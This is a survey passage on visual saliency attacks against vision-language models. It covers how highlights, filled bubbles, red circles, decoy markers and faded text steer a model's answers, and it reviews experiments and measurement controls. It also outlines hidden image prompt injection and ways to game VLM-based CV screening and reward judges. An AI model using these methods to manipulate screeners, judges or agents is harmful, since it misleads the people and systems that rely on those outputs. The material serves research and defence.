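# Visual saliency attacks on multimodal models: changing answers through emphasis rather than content

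## What a visual saliency attack is

A visual saliency attack changes how strongly parts of an image stand out so that a vision-language model (VLM) gives a different answer. VLMs, often called multimodal models, take images and text as input and answer in text. The attacker might use a highlight, a colour, a drawn mark, or a change of size or contrast. The image still contains everything the model needs to answer correctly.

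The simplest case uses two pictures of the same four-option exam question. The first has an empty bubble beside each option. In the second, which is otherwise identical, the bubble beside a wrong option is filled in and that option's text is coloured. A tester shows a VLM each picture and asks for the correct letter. *biasing vlm response with visual stimuli*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes test items built this way from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

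Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond What They Say*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, for the colour of an eight-sided polygon, and it correctly answered purple. They then added marks to the image that endorsed the option "red", but left the polygon purple. The model answered red and did not mention the marks in its written reasoning.

### From pixels to an answer

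Most VLMs process an image in four steps:

1. Software cuts the image into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side.
2. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of its neighbours.
3. A smaller network, the projector, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.
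4. The language model takes the image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence, and produces the answer piece by piece.

Some newer designs drop the separate encoder and learn from pixels and text together. In either design, the model receives no separate input for formatting. A question typed into a chat window reaches the model as words without colour. In a screenshot, the letters and the yellow highlighting behind them occupy the same patches and are encoded in the same vectors, so nothing in the input marks the highlighting as decoration.

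At each layer, the language model combines information from different positions in the sequence. The model's attention is the set of weights it computes to determine how much each position contributes. Visual saliency is the degree to which a region of an image stands out from its surroundings by colour, contrast, size or position. Unlike attention, it is a property of the image and does not depend on the viewer. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on human viewers that ranks colour contrast and element size as the dominant cues for where people look first.

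A model's attention does not simply track visual saliency. Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026), in *SAVeS*, extracted attention maps from a VLM and found that the weights are often concentrated near the corners of the image, where there may be no relevant object. So a mark that stands out to a person may not receive high attention weights from a model, and it could still change the model's answer without them.

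### The formal statement

Write f for the model, x for the image, q for the question and y* for the right answer. The attacker picks a wrong answer b and an edit e. The attack succeeds on this item when

f(x, q) = y* and f(e(x), q) = b,

provided that e leaves the content of x unchanged. Rahimiakbar and colleagues set up their experiment in nearly these terms, with a cue that endorses some b other than y* while the visual evidence for the original task stays in place. Hinojosa and colleagues likewise compare the response to an image and query with the response to a modified version of the same scene.

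Any edit changes an image's pixels, but whether it changes the content depends on the question q. The content is the facts in the image that determine the right answer to q. An emphasis edit leaves those facts present and legible but changes how strongly they, or other parts of the image, stand out. A filled bubble beside "Sydney" is an emphasis edit if q is "What is the capital of Australia?", but it is part of the content if q is "Which option did the student choose?"

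Legibility needs care too, because an attacker can also de-emphasize the true answer, fading it so that something else dominates. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) rendered passages on white in greys from near-black to near-white, and in one condition kept a single wrong word, which they call a decoy, in crisp black. To check whether the models could still read the palest text, they had each model read single words at different contrasts. Accuracy rose sharply over a narrow band of contrast whose position depended on the model and the font size. Below that band, fading a word comes close to deleting it, so a changed answer there is little evidence that emphasis had an effect.

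The formal statement also requires a particular wrong answer. A model that switches from y* to some third option has become less accurate, but it hasn't followed the mark. With only two options, this distinction disappears because every error is the one the attacker wanted.

### The following rate and its control

The natural way to measure this over many items is to take the questions that the model answers correctly without the edit and calculate the share for which it picks b with the edit. This excludes cases where the model would have picked b anyway.

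The following rate alone, though, overstates the effect of emphasis. In an invented example, a model answers 80 questions correctly when nothing is marked. When option b is marked, the model switches to b on 28 of them, a following rate of 35%. When the same mark is in the margin, beside no option, the model still switches to b on 6 of the 80, or 7.5%. The margin mark doesn't emphasise b, so those switches must come from some other effect of disturbing the image. The effect of emphasising b is the difference, 22 of 80, or 27.5 percentage points.

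There are two reasons to expect the control figure to be above zero. The first is that VLM answers change when irrelevant details of an image change. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian et al., 2025) studied tasks in which markers only show the places a question asks about, such as two points in a photograph when the question is which point is closer to the camera. Changing the marker's colour, shape, size or label position shifted accuracy by up to 21% on the same image-question pairs, although no marker favoured an answer. The level of JPEG compression also had an effect.

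The other reason is selection. Some of the answers that were right without the mark were lucky guesses, and changing the image can make the model guess again. In the experiment of Rahimiakbar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 50 of 100 unmarked polygon scenes right. If it guessed evenly among five options whenever it did not know, roughly 12 of those 50 were lucky guesses. If it guessed again on those 12, two or three of the new answers would be b, even if it did not treat the mark as an endorsement.

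This matters more when the effect is small. With image marks alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the endorsed wrong colour on 44 of the 50 scenes, so subtracting a handful would hardly change the result. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, did so on 8 of 48, so a handful could be a large part of its result. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't test a neutral mark, so the number to subtract is unknown for both models.

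Related work does use controls of this kind. *MoGround* (2026) measures how often an accompanying caption makes a model abandon an answer it had got right from the image alone. Its controls replace the caption with one from another item, a word-scrambled version of the same caption, or neutral filler of equal length. The original caption flipped more answers than any control on all seven models tested. *Prior Directions* (2026) tests whether an outdated note misleads a model about where to click in a screenshot, and includes control runs with no note and with an irrelevant note.

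The closest thing to a visual version is in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), which presents the evidence for a question as an image of a passage. Turning all the text red, or the whole background yellow, shifted the model's behaviour only slightly. Applying the same colour to just the words that contained the answer shifted it far more. Since the colour is the same in both versions, the larger shift must come from where it is applied. The LessWrong post instead emphasises each option in turn, which at least shows whether the model's answers follow the emphasis.

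### Neighbouring attacks

Four other ways of attacking a VLM through its image input are easy to confuse with this one.

Conventional adversarial attacks use optimised perturbations, which are small pixel changes that an algorithm computes, usually from the model's gradients, to push the output towards a target. *Forbid Your Attention* (2026) is an attack of this kind, although it may sound like a saliency attack because it targets whatever the model focuses on. It changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 so that a person should see no difference, whereas an emphasis edit is usually in plain view.

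Typographic attacks add misleading words to an image. For example, in one of their tests, Hinojosa and colleagues place a sticker reading "SAFE" on the image of a scene. The sticker adds content because the original image did not include that claim.

Written instructions hidden in images, a form of prompt injection, go further and address the model directly. For example, a line of nearly invisible text on an invoice could instruct the model to approve payment. Commercial systems are also vulnerable. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an 81% success rate, by the looser of its two criteria, at making OpenAI's GPT-4o produce a chosen sentence as an image caption.

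Yu and colleagues took saved copies of real pages from Amazon, Booking and other sites and altered only the CSS, the code that governs appearance, for one item on each page. They changed the item's background, size or position but left its text, links and function intact. A pop-up attack, by contrast, adds a new object, such as a dialog box over a shopping page with a button that a model operating the browser could click.

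An attacker can combine these, as with a brightly coloured pop-up. If an experiment combines them, its results can't show which one changed the answer.

### Who could mount one

To carry out a saliency attack, an attacker needs only control over some of the pixels and a fair guess at the question the model will be asked. None of the edits described so far requires the model's weights or gradients, and most can be made with a word processor or a basic image editor. Querying the model helps the attacker find out which colour or mark works, but the edit can be made without it.

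An applicant who expects a VLM to screen a CV, or a supplier who expects one to summarise a report, chooses every colour and font size in the file and can predict roughly what the model has to decide. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* treats highlighting the answer-bearing words as a diagnostic rather than a deployable method, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. This limits a neutral party who wants to present evidence well, but not an attacker, who only has to know which answer he wants the model to give.

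A seller on a marketplace usually controls the photographs and wording of a listing, but the page's designer controls the size and background of the card around them. The designer can change the card for any item with the kind of CSS edit that Yu and colleagues made.

Anyone who submits an image for scoring is in a similar position to the document's author. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2025) examines VLMs that grade how well a generated picture matches its prompt. Developers also use these scores as reward signals when training new image generators, so an inflated score could shape another model.

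Some versions are harder to carry out. Hinojosa and colleagues built an automated attacker that takes images of rooms where a robot might act and draws a white circle over the object that matters and red circles over unrelated ones. To do that against a working robot, someone would have to alter the camera's images before they reach the model.

### Names, and marks that carry a message

The field has not settled on a name, and the terms in use differ in scope. Ide and colleagues use "stealth visual prompts" for changes to how text looks that leave the words the same. These changes are stealthy because readers take the visible colour for ordinary formatting. The LessWrong post uses "visual agreeableness" for a systematic tendency to favour the option that shows emphasis or the user's intent. Hinojosa and colleagues' term, "semantic steering", covers changes to the prompt as well as to the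 image, but only their marks on the image are emphasis edits.

Hwang and colleagues have the broadest list of edits, which they call "visual biases". Their boxes around objects and brightness adjustment fit the definition of an emphasis edit, but writing a keyword or the full instruction across the picture does not, and a beauty filter that reshapes faces arguably changes content. A result for "visual biases" as a whole therefore mixes emphasis edits with other kinds of edit. The word "bias" does suit many of these experiments, because they were not designed with an attacker in mind. Yu and colleagues, for example, present theirs as a study of agents' preferences on harmless pages. The same edit becomes an attack when someone makes it to get a particular answer.

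A harder disagreement concerns marks that mean something by themselves. The LessWrong post distinguishes its two formats on this basis, since a filled bubble with coloured text suggests that the user has chosen that option, while a doubled font size does not explicitly suggest a choice. Hinojosa and colleagues picked red circles because people associate them with danger, and used white ones as a neutral anchor. A box around an object can look like confirmation that a detector found it. Ide and colleagues meant to use colour as a semantically neutral signal, but when they ran single coloured words through CLIP, a widely used image-and-text encoder, the hue alone moved the encoding along a scale from bad to good.

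All of these still count as emphasis edits under the definition above, because they don't change the right answer to the question. Canberra is still the capital of Australia when the bubble next to Sydney is filled in. But the filled bubble also gives the model information about what a person thinks or wants, and a critic can fairly call that added content. A model that follows the bubble may be deferring to an apparent choice, which a larger font doesn't indicate. Averaging results across the two kinds of mark hides this difference.

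## Why a drawn mark redirects a model

The idea that a simple mark can steer a model comes from research on making CLIP more useful, not on attacks. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) drew red circles on photographs and found that a circle around an object made CLIP match descriptions to that object, although nobody had trained it to do so.

### How a circle selects part of a photograph

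CLIP takes an image and a piece of text and returns a score, s(i, t), for how well they match, rather than a written answer. One network turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the text, and the score is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions. OpenAI trained both networks on 400 million captioned images, so that an image would score higher with its own caption than with other captions.

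This is enough to classify a photograph: score it against "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat", and take the higher. It doesn't show where the dog is. The usual way to find out is to crop the photograph around each candidate region and score the crops. Shtedritski and colleagues instead made a full copy of the photograph for each candidate and circled a different candidate in each copy. Given a phrase q, such as "fourth dog from the right", they chose the candidate whose copy scored highest:

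â = argmaxₐ s(iₐ, t_q)

Here iₐ is the photograph with candidate a circled, and t_q is the text of the phrase. The copies differ only in where the circle is. If CLIP processed the circle as just extra red ink, the copies would get nearly equal scores and the choice would be close to random.

In the simplest test, CLIP had to match the names of body parts to points on photographs of birds. Random guessing got 8.2% right, cropping the photograph around each point got 15.8%, and drawing a red circle around each point got 46.5%. Circles probably did better than crops because they keep the rest of the bird in view, which shows whether a patch of brown feathers is a wing or a belly.

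Shtedritski and colleagues used the same test to compare markers. Averaged over colours and sizes, circles scored 33.5%, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. Crosses may do badly partly because they cover the point they mark. Among circles, red averaged 36.4% and the other four colours between 32.4% and 34.3%. They point out that purple is rarer in photographs than red and so should stand out more, yet it did worse. This is evidence that contrast isn't the whole explanation, but it is weak because changing the size of a red circle moved the score by more than the gap between red and purple.

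The harder test used referring expressions, phrases that pick out one object in a photograph. Some regions, such as faces, are so prominent that they score highly with every phrase. To correct for this, Shtedritski and colleagues subtracted each circled copy's average score over all the phrases in the dataset. The table compares their results with the crop-based baseline of an earlier method, ReCLIP, as the percentage of phrases for which each method chose the right object.

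| Test set | Cropping | Red circle |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, people | 43.5 | 58.6 |
| RefCOCO, other objects | 39.0 | 39.9 |
| RefCOCO+, people | 50.1 | 63.9 |
| RefCOCO+, other objects | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| RefCOCOg, mixed | 57.2 | 58.9 |

Nearly all of the advantage is on people. For other objects, the circle was barely better than a crop.

### Where the ability came from

Shtedritski and colleagues think CLIP learned about red circles from the web, where people draw them on pictures to point things out. To check, they searched 6 million images from YFCC15M, a public dataset that forms part of CLIP's training data. They trained a classifier to find images with drawn annotations and inspected its 10,000 highest-scoring images by hand. Seventy of these had annotations, or roughly 1 in 86,000 of all the images searched. The true number may be higher, since the classifier could have missed some.

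If the examples are that rare, only a large model trained on a lot of data should learn from them, and the results mostly fit. On the bird test, the best CLIP model got 58.2% with red circles, and the weakest of those trained on the same 400 million images got 19.1%. A model about the same size as the best one, but trained on 15 million images, got 15.0%. The best model also takes images at a higher resolution, and a version with the same number of parameters but lower resolution got 47.9%. So about 10 of the 39 points between best and weakest probably have more to do with how clearly a thin circle shows up at the model's input resolution than with model capacity.

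Models trained on LAION-2B, a dataset of 2 billion images, are an exception. The LAION model scored 33.9%, compared with 47.9% for the original CLIP, though it had the same architecture and five times the data. Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that filtering LAION for attractive pictures removed the annotated ones, which would explain why more data made the ability weaker. The advantage on people would also fit this explanation if the circles in CLIP's training data are mostly around people in news photographs. The researchers didn't test this directly by training one copy of CLIP with the annotated images and one without.

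### What else the circle brought with it

News outlets circle missing people and suspects, so CLIP could have learned to associate circles with crime as well as to treat them as pointers. Shtedritski and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial faces and 1,352 people cropped from ordinary photographs. CLIP chose between labels such as "honest person", "person" and "thief". For the model that did best on the bird test, a red circle raised the share of criminal labels from 29.8% to 47.9% on the photographs and from 63.9% to 80.9% on the artificial faces. The starting rates are too high for the labels to mean much in absolute terms, but the circle still caused the rise.

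Each crop contains one person, so the circle didn't single anyone out, and pointing can't easily explain the rise in criminal labels. The differences between models support this. For the model worst at using circles to find birds' body parts, the share of criminal labels on the photographs still rose from 22.9% to 46.9%. Another model was considerably better at finding the body parts, but its share rose by only 3.9 points on the photographs and fell by 5.2 on the artificial faces. It seems a model can learn what a circle suggests about a person without learning to use it well as a pointer.

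The experiment can't show whether the circle matters or just its colour, because Shtedritski and colleagues didn't draw green circles on these people. Colour is a real possibility, since Ide and colleagues found that hue alone shifts CLIP's encoding of a word.

### Attention goes to marked places first

CLIP compresses the whole image into one vector before comparing it with the text. A VLM's language model receives separate patch vectors, so researchers can measure how much it uses a marked part of the image. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) does this with pairs of images. The first image has one point marked "Ref", and the second has four candidate points marked A to D, from which the model must choose the one that corresponds to Ref. Both images show the same scene in the HPatches version of the task, but the SPair-71k version uses different objects of the same kind, so the model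 might have to match one cat's left ear to another's.

The vision encoder processes the two images separately, so the comparison has to happen in the language model, where the patches of the second image can draw on those of the first. Each layer of a language model computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, and each set belongs to an attention head. Zhaoning Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that carry the comparison. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image, while keeping its total amount the same, cut accuracy on HPatches from 76.2% to 44.0%. Interfering with other sets of heads cost at most 2.4 points. So for these heads, where the attention goes does affect the answer. (On SPair-71k the same interference cost only about 2 points, and the model was much less accurate to begin with.)

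Each wrong option in the second image also has a counterpart in the first, but that counterpart is unmarked. Much of the attention from the wrong options went to the Ref marker, and almost none went to their own counterparts. Zhang then drew identical, unlabelled markers on those counterparts as decoys. This is an emphasis edit, since the Ref label and the right answer stay the same. The wrong options' attention moved to the decoys. In one example, 38% of option A's attention to the first image had gone to Ref and 0.1% to A's counterpart. With the decoys, 8% went to Ref and 36% to the counterpart, and the model switched its answer to A, although the right answer was D.

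Zhang concludes that salience acts as a gate, directing attention to the marked places, and that similarity of content then determines how much attention each place gets. Similarity still mattered, since the right option attended to Ref more than the wrong options did. With the decoys in place, this gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 11 because the wrong options had other marked places to attend to. The example shows that an answer can follow a decoy, but the wider gap is a reason not to assume that decoys generally ruin the comparison.

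Zhang also moved the Ref marker to the counterpart of a wrong option. The question is about whichever point Ref marks, so this changes the right answer and isn't an emphasis edit. Attention followed the marker, and the newly correct option attended to Ref's new location 5.2 points more than the other options did. The old right answer kept a preference of 0.9 points for its true counterpart, which no longer had a marker, so content attracted some attention without a mark, though in this case only about a sixth as much.

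It might seem that a model with weak comparisons just needs to concentrate its attention more. A head computes a score sⱼ for each location j and turns the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(βsⱼ) / Σₖ exp(βsₖ)

β is normally 1. Setting it to 2 squares the ratio between any two weights, so a location with three times the weight of another gets nine times as much. Concentrating attention this way helps only if the scores already favour the right place. Zhang tried 1.5 and 2, and neither raised accuracy on HPatches or SPair-71k.

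Changing the scores did help. When Zhang used 2,000 examples to retrain the part of the 32 heads that computes them, accuracy on SPair-71k rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. Most of the change in attention was a drop in attention from the wrong options to the marked reference. Training can therefore change how strongly a marker attracts attention.

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) steered the attention of certain heads in a VLM towards an object in a photograph, without drawing a mark, and checked whether the model's description then referred to that object. It often did, while steering randomly chosen heads from the same range of layers worked much less well. Together with the decoys, this makes it plausible that a mark can change what the model writes by moving the attention of particular heads.

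### Most attention maps show something else

An attention map doesn't necessarily show which parts of an image produced an answer. An attention head's output is the sum Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ is the attention weight on location j and vⱼ is the vector that location contributes. A location with a large weight but a tiny vector therefore adds almost nothing to the output.

Attention sinks are common in VLMs. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for them in ten models, defining a sink as an image patch outside the object in question that gets at least 100 times an even share of the attention. In seven of the ten, a handful of sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of all attention to the image in the layer where they were strongest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four patches received 66%.

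They then removed the sinks by editing the vectors that attract attention to them. In the four affected models where every layer can attend to the whole prompt, accuracy changed by at most three points, and Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same answer 99% of the time. The attention map, however, changed completely. Before the edit, the patch with the most attention was never on the object in question. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. This happened because the sinks were gone, since the object itself got no more attention than before.

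Gemma-4 is an exception. Its sinks contribute vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changes the output, so not every model's sinks can be ignored.

Attention also collects at the edges of images. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) tested four VLMs on 1,800 questions about images. The outermost ring of patches got 1.2 to 1.5 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In every model, the patch with the most attention was in a corner, with 2.3 to 7.8 times its even share. When people marked the regions that mattered for the same questions, they covered the outer ring about half as often as an even spread would. These results extend to more models what Hinojosa and colleagues saw in the corners of their maps.

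Pushing attention towards more sensible places doesn't reliably help either. Berger and colleagues rewarded a model during training for attending to a rectangle in the centre of the image. It averaged 63.4 across 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for the same training without the reward. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues redirected attention from attention sinks to the image, the object in question received up to 2.6 times as much attention, but accuracy didn't change.

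In a saliency attack that uses a red circle, the area a heatmap highlights is poor evidence of whether the circle changed the answer. Zhaoning Zhang's result is more convincing because it comes from changing the attention of specific heads and measuring the effect on accuracy.

### People, models and the question asked

What stands out in a scene has less effect on where people look when they are searching for something. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Han Zhang (2026) tested whether models show the same pattern, using 4,887 photographs that already had eye-tracking data. Ten people had searched each photograph for an object, such as a bottle, and ten others had viewed it freely to remember it later. Zhang gave Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B similar instructions and asked them to list the points they would look at.

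The table gives the average correlation between Qwen's points and where people looked, in photographs that contained the object. A value of 1 means the two maps match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | People searching | People viewing freely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, told to search | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, told to view freely | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Finding a visible bottle is easy, so the first figure may show only that Qwen can locate objects. When the object was absent, Qwen's match with people searching for it fell to 0.45, still well above the 0.19 for people viewing freely. Gemma's results were similar.

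The models named these points, and could have done so from general knowledge of where people look. Han Zhang also built maps from the attention weights. These maps matched people less well but changed with the task in the same way. To get that match, Zhang chose the layers that best fitted human data on 54 pilot photographs and blanked out two corners that acted as attention sinks.

Han Zhang added no marks to the photographs, but the results suggest that a mark should have less effect when the question names what to look for ("What does the sign say?") and more when the model has to work out what is relevant ("Is this room safe?"). If so, a following rate measured with one kind of question won't apply to the other.

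### When the true detail is easy to miss

*Pattern over Pixels* (Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo, 2026) provides the closest evidence on fading the right answer instead of marking a wrong one. It tests whether models notice one odd element in a repeated design. The researchers took 30 web pages with repeated elements, such as a stack of equally wide cards, and changed the width of one card to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120% of the others. The model got a screenshot and the page's HTML with that card's width blanked out, and had to fill in the number. An answer of 100% means the model followed the pattern instead of the picture.

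Five commercial models, tested in March 2026, gave the answer "100%" to about 70% of the card questions on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did so on 26%, and the other four on 69% to 88%. The models gave this answer more often when the deviation was small, averaging 82% for a card at 110% width and 51% for a card at 80%. For changes in the font size of one piece of text, which are harder to see, they answered "100%" to 80% of the questions on average across all sizes.

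Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the less a detail stands out, the more often the model replaces it with the expected value. The trend is clear, but visibility is not the only thing that changes. A card at 120% width differs from its neighbours by as much as one at 80%, yet models gave its width as 100% in 77% of cases, against 51% for the 80% card. The HTML also lists the neighbours' width as 100%, so the model has written evidence for the wrong answer as well as a visual pattern. Cards at 110% and 80% also have different correct answers, so comparing them isn't a test of emphasis.

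In one condition that comes closer, they put eight opaque rectangles at random positions on the screenshot and left the card's true width unchanged. The average rate of pattern answers on cards rose from 70% to 74%, and the rates for individual models changed by −2 to +9 percentage points. The effect is small, and some of it could come from rectangles that happened to cover the evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues had a separate model sort 237 wrong answers that came with an explanation, 192 of them from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 59%, the explanation described the odd element as looking the same as its neighbours. In 15%, it noted the difference, but the model still chose the answer that fit the pattern. The rest discussed only the HTML. If these explanations are accurate, the models usually fail to detect the difference. Fading a detail would exploit this failure, and would work best where the model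 is already biased toward the wrong answer, such as when one price differs in a column of otherwise identical ones.

### Three explanations for a changed answer

Suppose a VLM answers a multiple-choice question correctly, then switches to option b when someone draws a tick beside b. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **The mark redirects processing.** The model draws more on the patches around b, as it would with any mark that stands out there. Zhaoning Zhang's decoys are the best evidence for this.
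- **The mark has a learned meaning.** Ticks go with right answers in the training data, so the model treats the tick as evidence for b. The criminal labels that CLIP gave to circled people look like this.
- **The rest of the image becomes harder to read.** The tick covers something or disturbs how the model encodes the text nearby, and the model falls back on a guess or an expectation.

More than one can be true at once. A red circle on a person could both direct CLIP to that person and make the person look like a suspect. But the explanations predict different results if the experimenter changes the mark:

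| Change | Redirected processing | Learned meaning | Harder to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the tick for a cross of the same size and colour | Still favours b | Turns against b | Little difference |
| Move the tick to an empty margin | Effect on b disappears | Effect on b mostly disappears | Some errors remain, spread over the options |
| Ask the model to copy out the right option | Copies it correctly | Copies it correctly | Makes mistakes |

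The swap is the most useful of these tests because the two marks can have the same amount of ink in the same place. The cross should go beside the option, not in a box, because people select an answer on many forms by putting a cross in a box.

Looking inside the model may not distinguish the first two explanations. An experimenter could restore the attention pattern from the unmarked image, or copy hidden states between the marked and unmarked runs, and see whether the right answer returns. If restoring the attention pattern brings it back, the mark worked through attention. But the model may need to attend to a tick to pick up its meaning, so the same result would fit either explanation, and the experimenter would still have to try the cross.

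## Marked answer options in questions shown as images

The exam question with a filled bubble comes from an experiment on four models that were current in mid-2024. In *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*, Lim and Lee (2024) turned questions from two text benchmarks, MMLU and Social IQa, into images. Social IQa has three-option questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. Lim and Lee made an unmarked image of each question and other versions with a different option marked in each, then compared how often the model chose each letter.

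The MMLU images came in two formats. One marked an option with a filled bubble and coloured text, and the other only doubled its font size. For Social IQa, one layout used a filled bubble and yellow highlighting, and the other imitated a web page with one option highlighted in light blue.

### Four models, four results

The table shows the percentage-point change in an option's share of answers when it was marked. In the MMLU column, the option was marked with a filled bubble and coloured text.

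| Model | MMLU | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +30 to +45 | Large shifts in both layouts |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mostly between Gemini and Claude | Similar shifts in both layouts |
| Claude Haiku | At most about +20 | Small shifts in one layout, up to +65 in the other |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No significant shift | Not reported |

Gemini's accuracy on MMLU fell by up to 23 points, with the largest loss when option C was marked. Claude's fell by 0 to 7 points. GPT-4o-mini's fell for some marked options and rose slightly for others.

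Accuracy can rise because the marked option is sometimes correct. For the same reason, misleading marks lowered Gemini's accuracy by more than the overall 23 points. If C was correct on a quarter of the questions, and marking it did no harm there, accuracy on the rest must have fallen by about 31 points on average.

None of these figures is a following rate, because the shifts include answers that were wrong to begin with. Lim and Lee describe the models as first answering the questions correctly, but LLaVA got only about half of the unmarked MMLU questions right, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose, which would have been impossible from 100%. There was also no control with a neutral mark. Still, Gemini's answers moved by at least 30 points towards whichever option was marked, which a general disturbance of the image wouldn't cause.

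LLaVA's result is harder to interpret. The model may have detected the marks but not been influenced by them, or it may not have detected them. The lack of a statistically significant shift also doesn't rule out a real effect.

On Social IQa, Claude barely reacted to marks in one layout, but in the other it chose C on every question when C was marked. If the right answers were spread evenly over the three options, it would have got about a third of them right. Claude would have seemed robust if tested only on MMLU or the first Social IQa layout. The layouts differ in several ways, including highlight colour, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

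### What a larger font can show

Lim and Lee's font size result comes closer to isolating emphasis than their other results. Unlike a filled bubble or the marks Rahimiakbar and colleagues used to endorse a wrong colour, a larger font doesn't suggest that anyone has chosen the option.

The evidence on enlarged answer options is limited to a plot of token probabilities for GPT-4o-mini, without exact values. The plot shows the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D before it answers. The enlarged option gained more probability than any other, but this need not change the answer. In a hypothetical case, enlarging B raises its probability from 5% to 20% and lowers the right answer's from 85% to 70%. If the model gives its most probable letter, it still answers correctly.

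Larger text may also just be easier to read. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares how well models answer questions given as text and as images. It finds that very small fonts hurt accuracy, but that the benefit of larger ones levels off. When the font size of MMLU questions went from 32 to 48 points, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.3% in Arial but fell from 75.3% to 73.4% in a Roman font. Doubling the font size could make tiny text much easier to read, but probably helps little if the text is already comfortable to read.

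Colour raises a similar problem for the bubble format. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) reports that most tested models did better with coloured text than with black, so colouring one option could make it easier to read as well as making it look chosen. Applying the same change to every option would control for legibility. If doubling the size of all four options doesn't change the answers but doubling only b shifts them to b, the difference in size explains the shift.

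### Choosing at random between near-identical options

A model's knowledge complicates all of these tests, since a model can resist a mark because it is sure of the answer or follow one because it was guessing anyway. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoided this by using questions with no right answer. In each of the 100 text items and 100 image items in their benchmark, RandomBench, the model is asked to choose at random between equivalent options. They call picking one option far too often "stochastic collapse".

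They gave each item to seven models 50 times. They told the models to output only their choice, without written reasoning, and set the sampling temperature to 1.0, at which a model draws its output in proportion to its own probabilities. If pₖ is the share of the 50 trials in which the model chose option k, and there are K options, then the randomness index is

RI = −(Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln K

The numerator is Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are, and dividing by ln K puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that always makes the same choice scores 0, and one that divides its choices evenly scores 1. With 50 trials and four options, a model choosing at random would average about 0.98, because chance makes the counts slightly uneven.

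Five of the image items test saliency with small differences in features such as blur, brightness, opacity and colour depth. One shows a row of four otherwise identical roses, the third with a 1% blur on its edge that a person would notice only by comparing the flowers carefully. With English instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred rose 44 times out of 50. If its other six choices all went to one other rose, the formula gives 0.26, the index Zheng and colleagues report.

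The table gives each model's average index over all 100 image items and the roses it chose most often. Most of these items test things other than saliency.

| Model | Index, English | Index, Chinese | Most frequent roses, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.47 | Third 44 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.27 | 0.32 | Third 25, first 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.28 | 0.29 | Third 30, second 18 |
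| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.46 | 0.48 | Third 28, second 22 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.58 | 0.63 | Second 41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.67 | 0.23 | Second 37, third 12 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.68 | 0.45 | Third 36 |

The low averages don't show that visual features are the cause. Claude scored only 0.11 on the English text items, which contained no images. Zheng and colleagues argue that images make the collapse worse, and in English all seven models did score lower on images than on text. In Chinese, though, Claude, Doubao and Kimi scored higher on images. The image and text sets also contain different tasks, so their items aren't matched pairs.

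The blurred rose is in one of the two middle positions, which the models seem to choose more often, so position may explain some of the choices that Zheng and colleagues attribute to the blur. Qwen made all 50 of its choices in the middle, split almost evenly between the blurred rose and the sharp one beside it. Gemini made 48 there and Kimi 49, while Doubao mostly chose the sharp one. Elsewhere in the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found a preference for central positions, and several models favoured one position even among identical slips of paper. They acknowledge that position could also explain their results on optical illusions. Testing a row of four sharp roses, and rows with the blur moved to each position, would show how much of the effect comes from the blur.

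GPT 5.1 spread its choices fairly widely among the roses, but when the options differed in brightness, it picked the same one almost every time in both languages. No model settled on a single option in all five saliency items, but each showed a clear preference in at least one. So sensitivity to saliency isn't a single trait that a model has more or less of, and a test with one kind of edit can't establish that a model resists another kind. Lim and Lee's results for Claude suggest the same.

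Marks with an explicit meaning worked more uniformly. When one option carried a "Recommended" label, every model overwhelmingly chose it. Presenting an option as the default had a weaker effect. The label adds a claim to the image, so it is closer to a typographic attack than to a change in brightness. Each of these results rests on a single item, but they suggest that 2026 models, like earlier ones, respond differently to a filled bubble than to a larger font.

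### Why a preference need not cause an error

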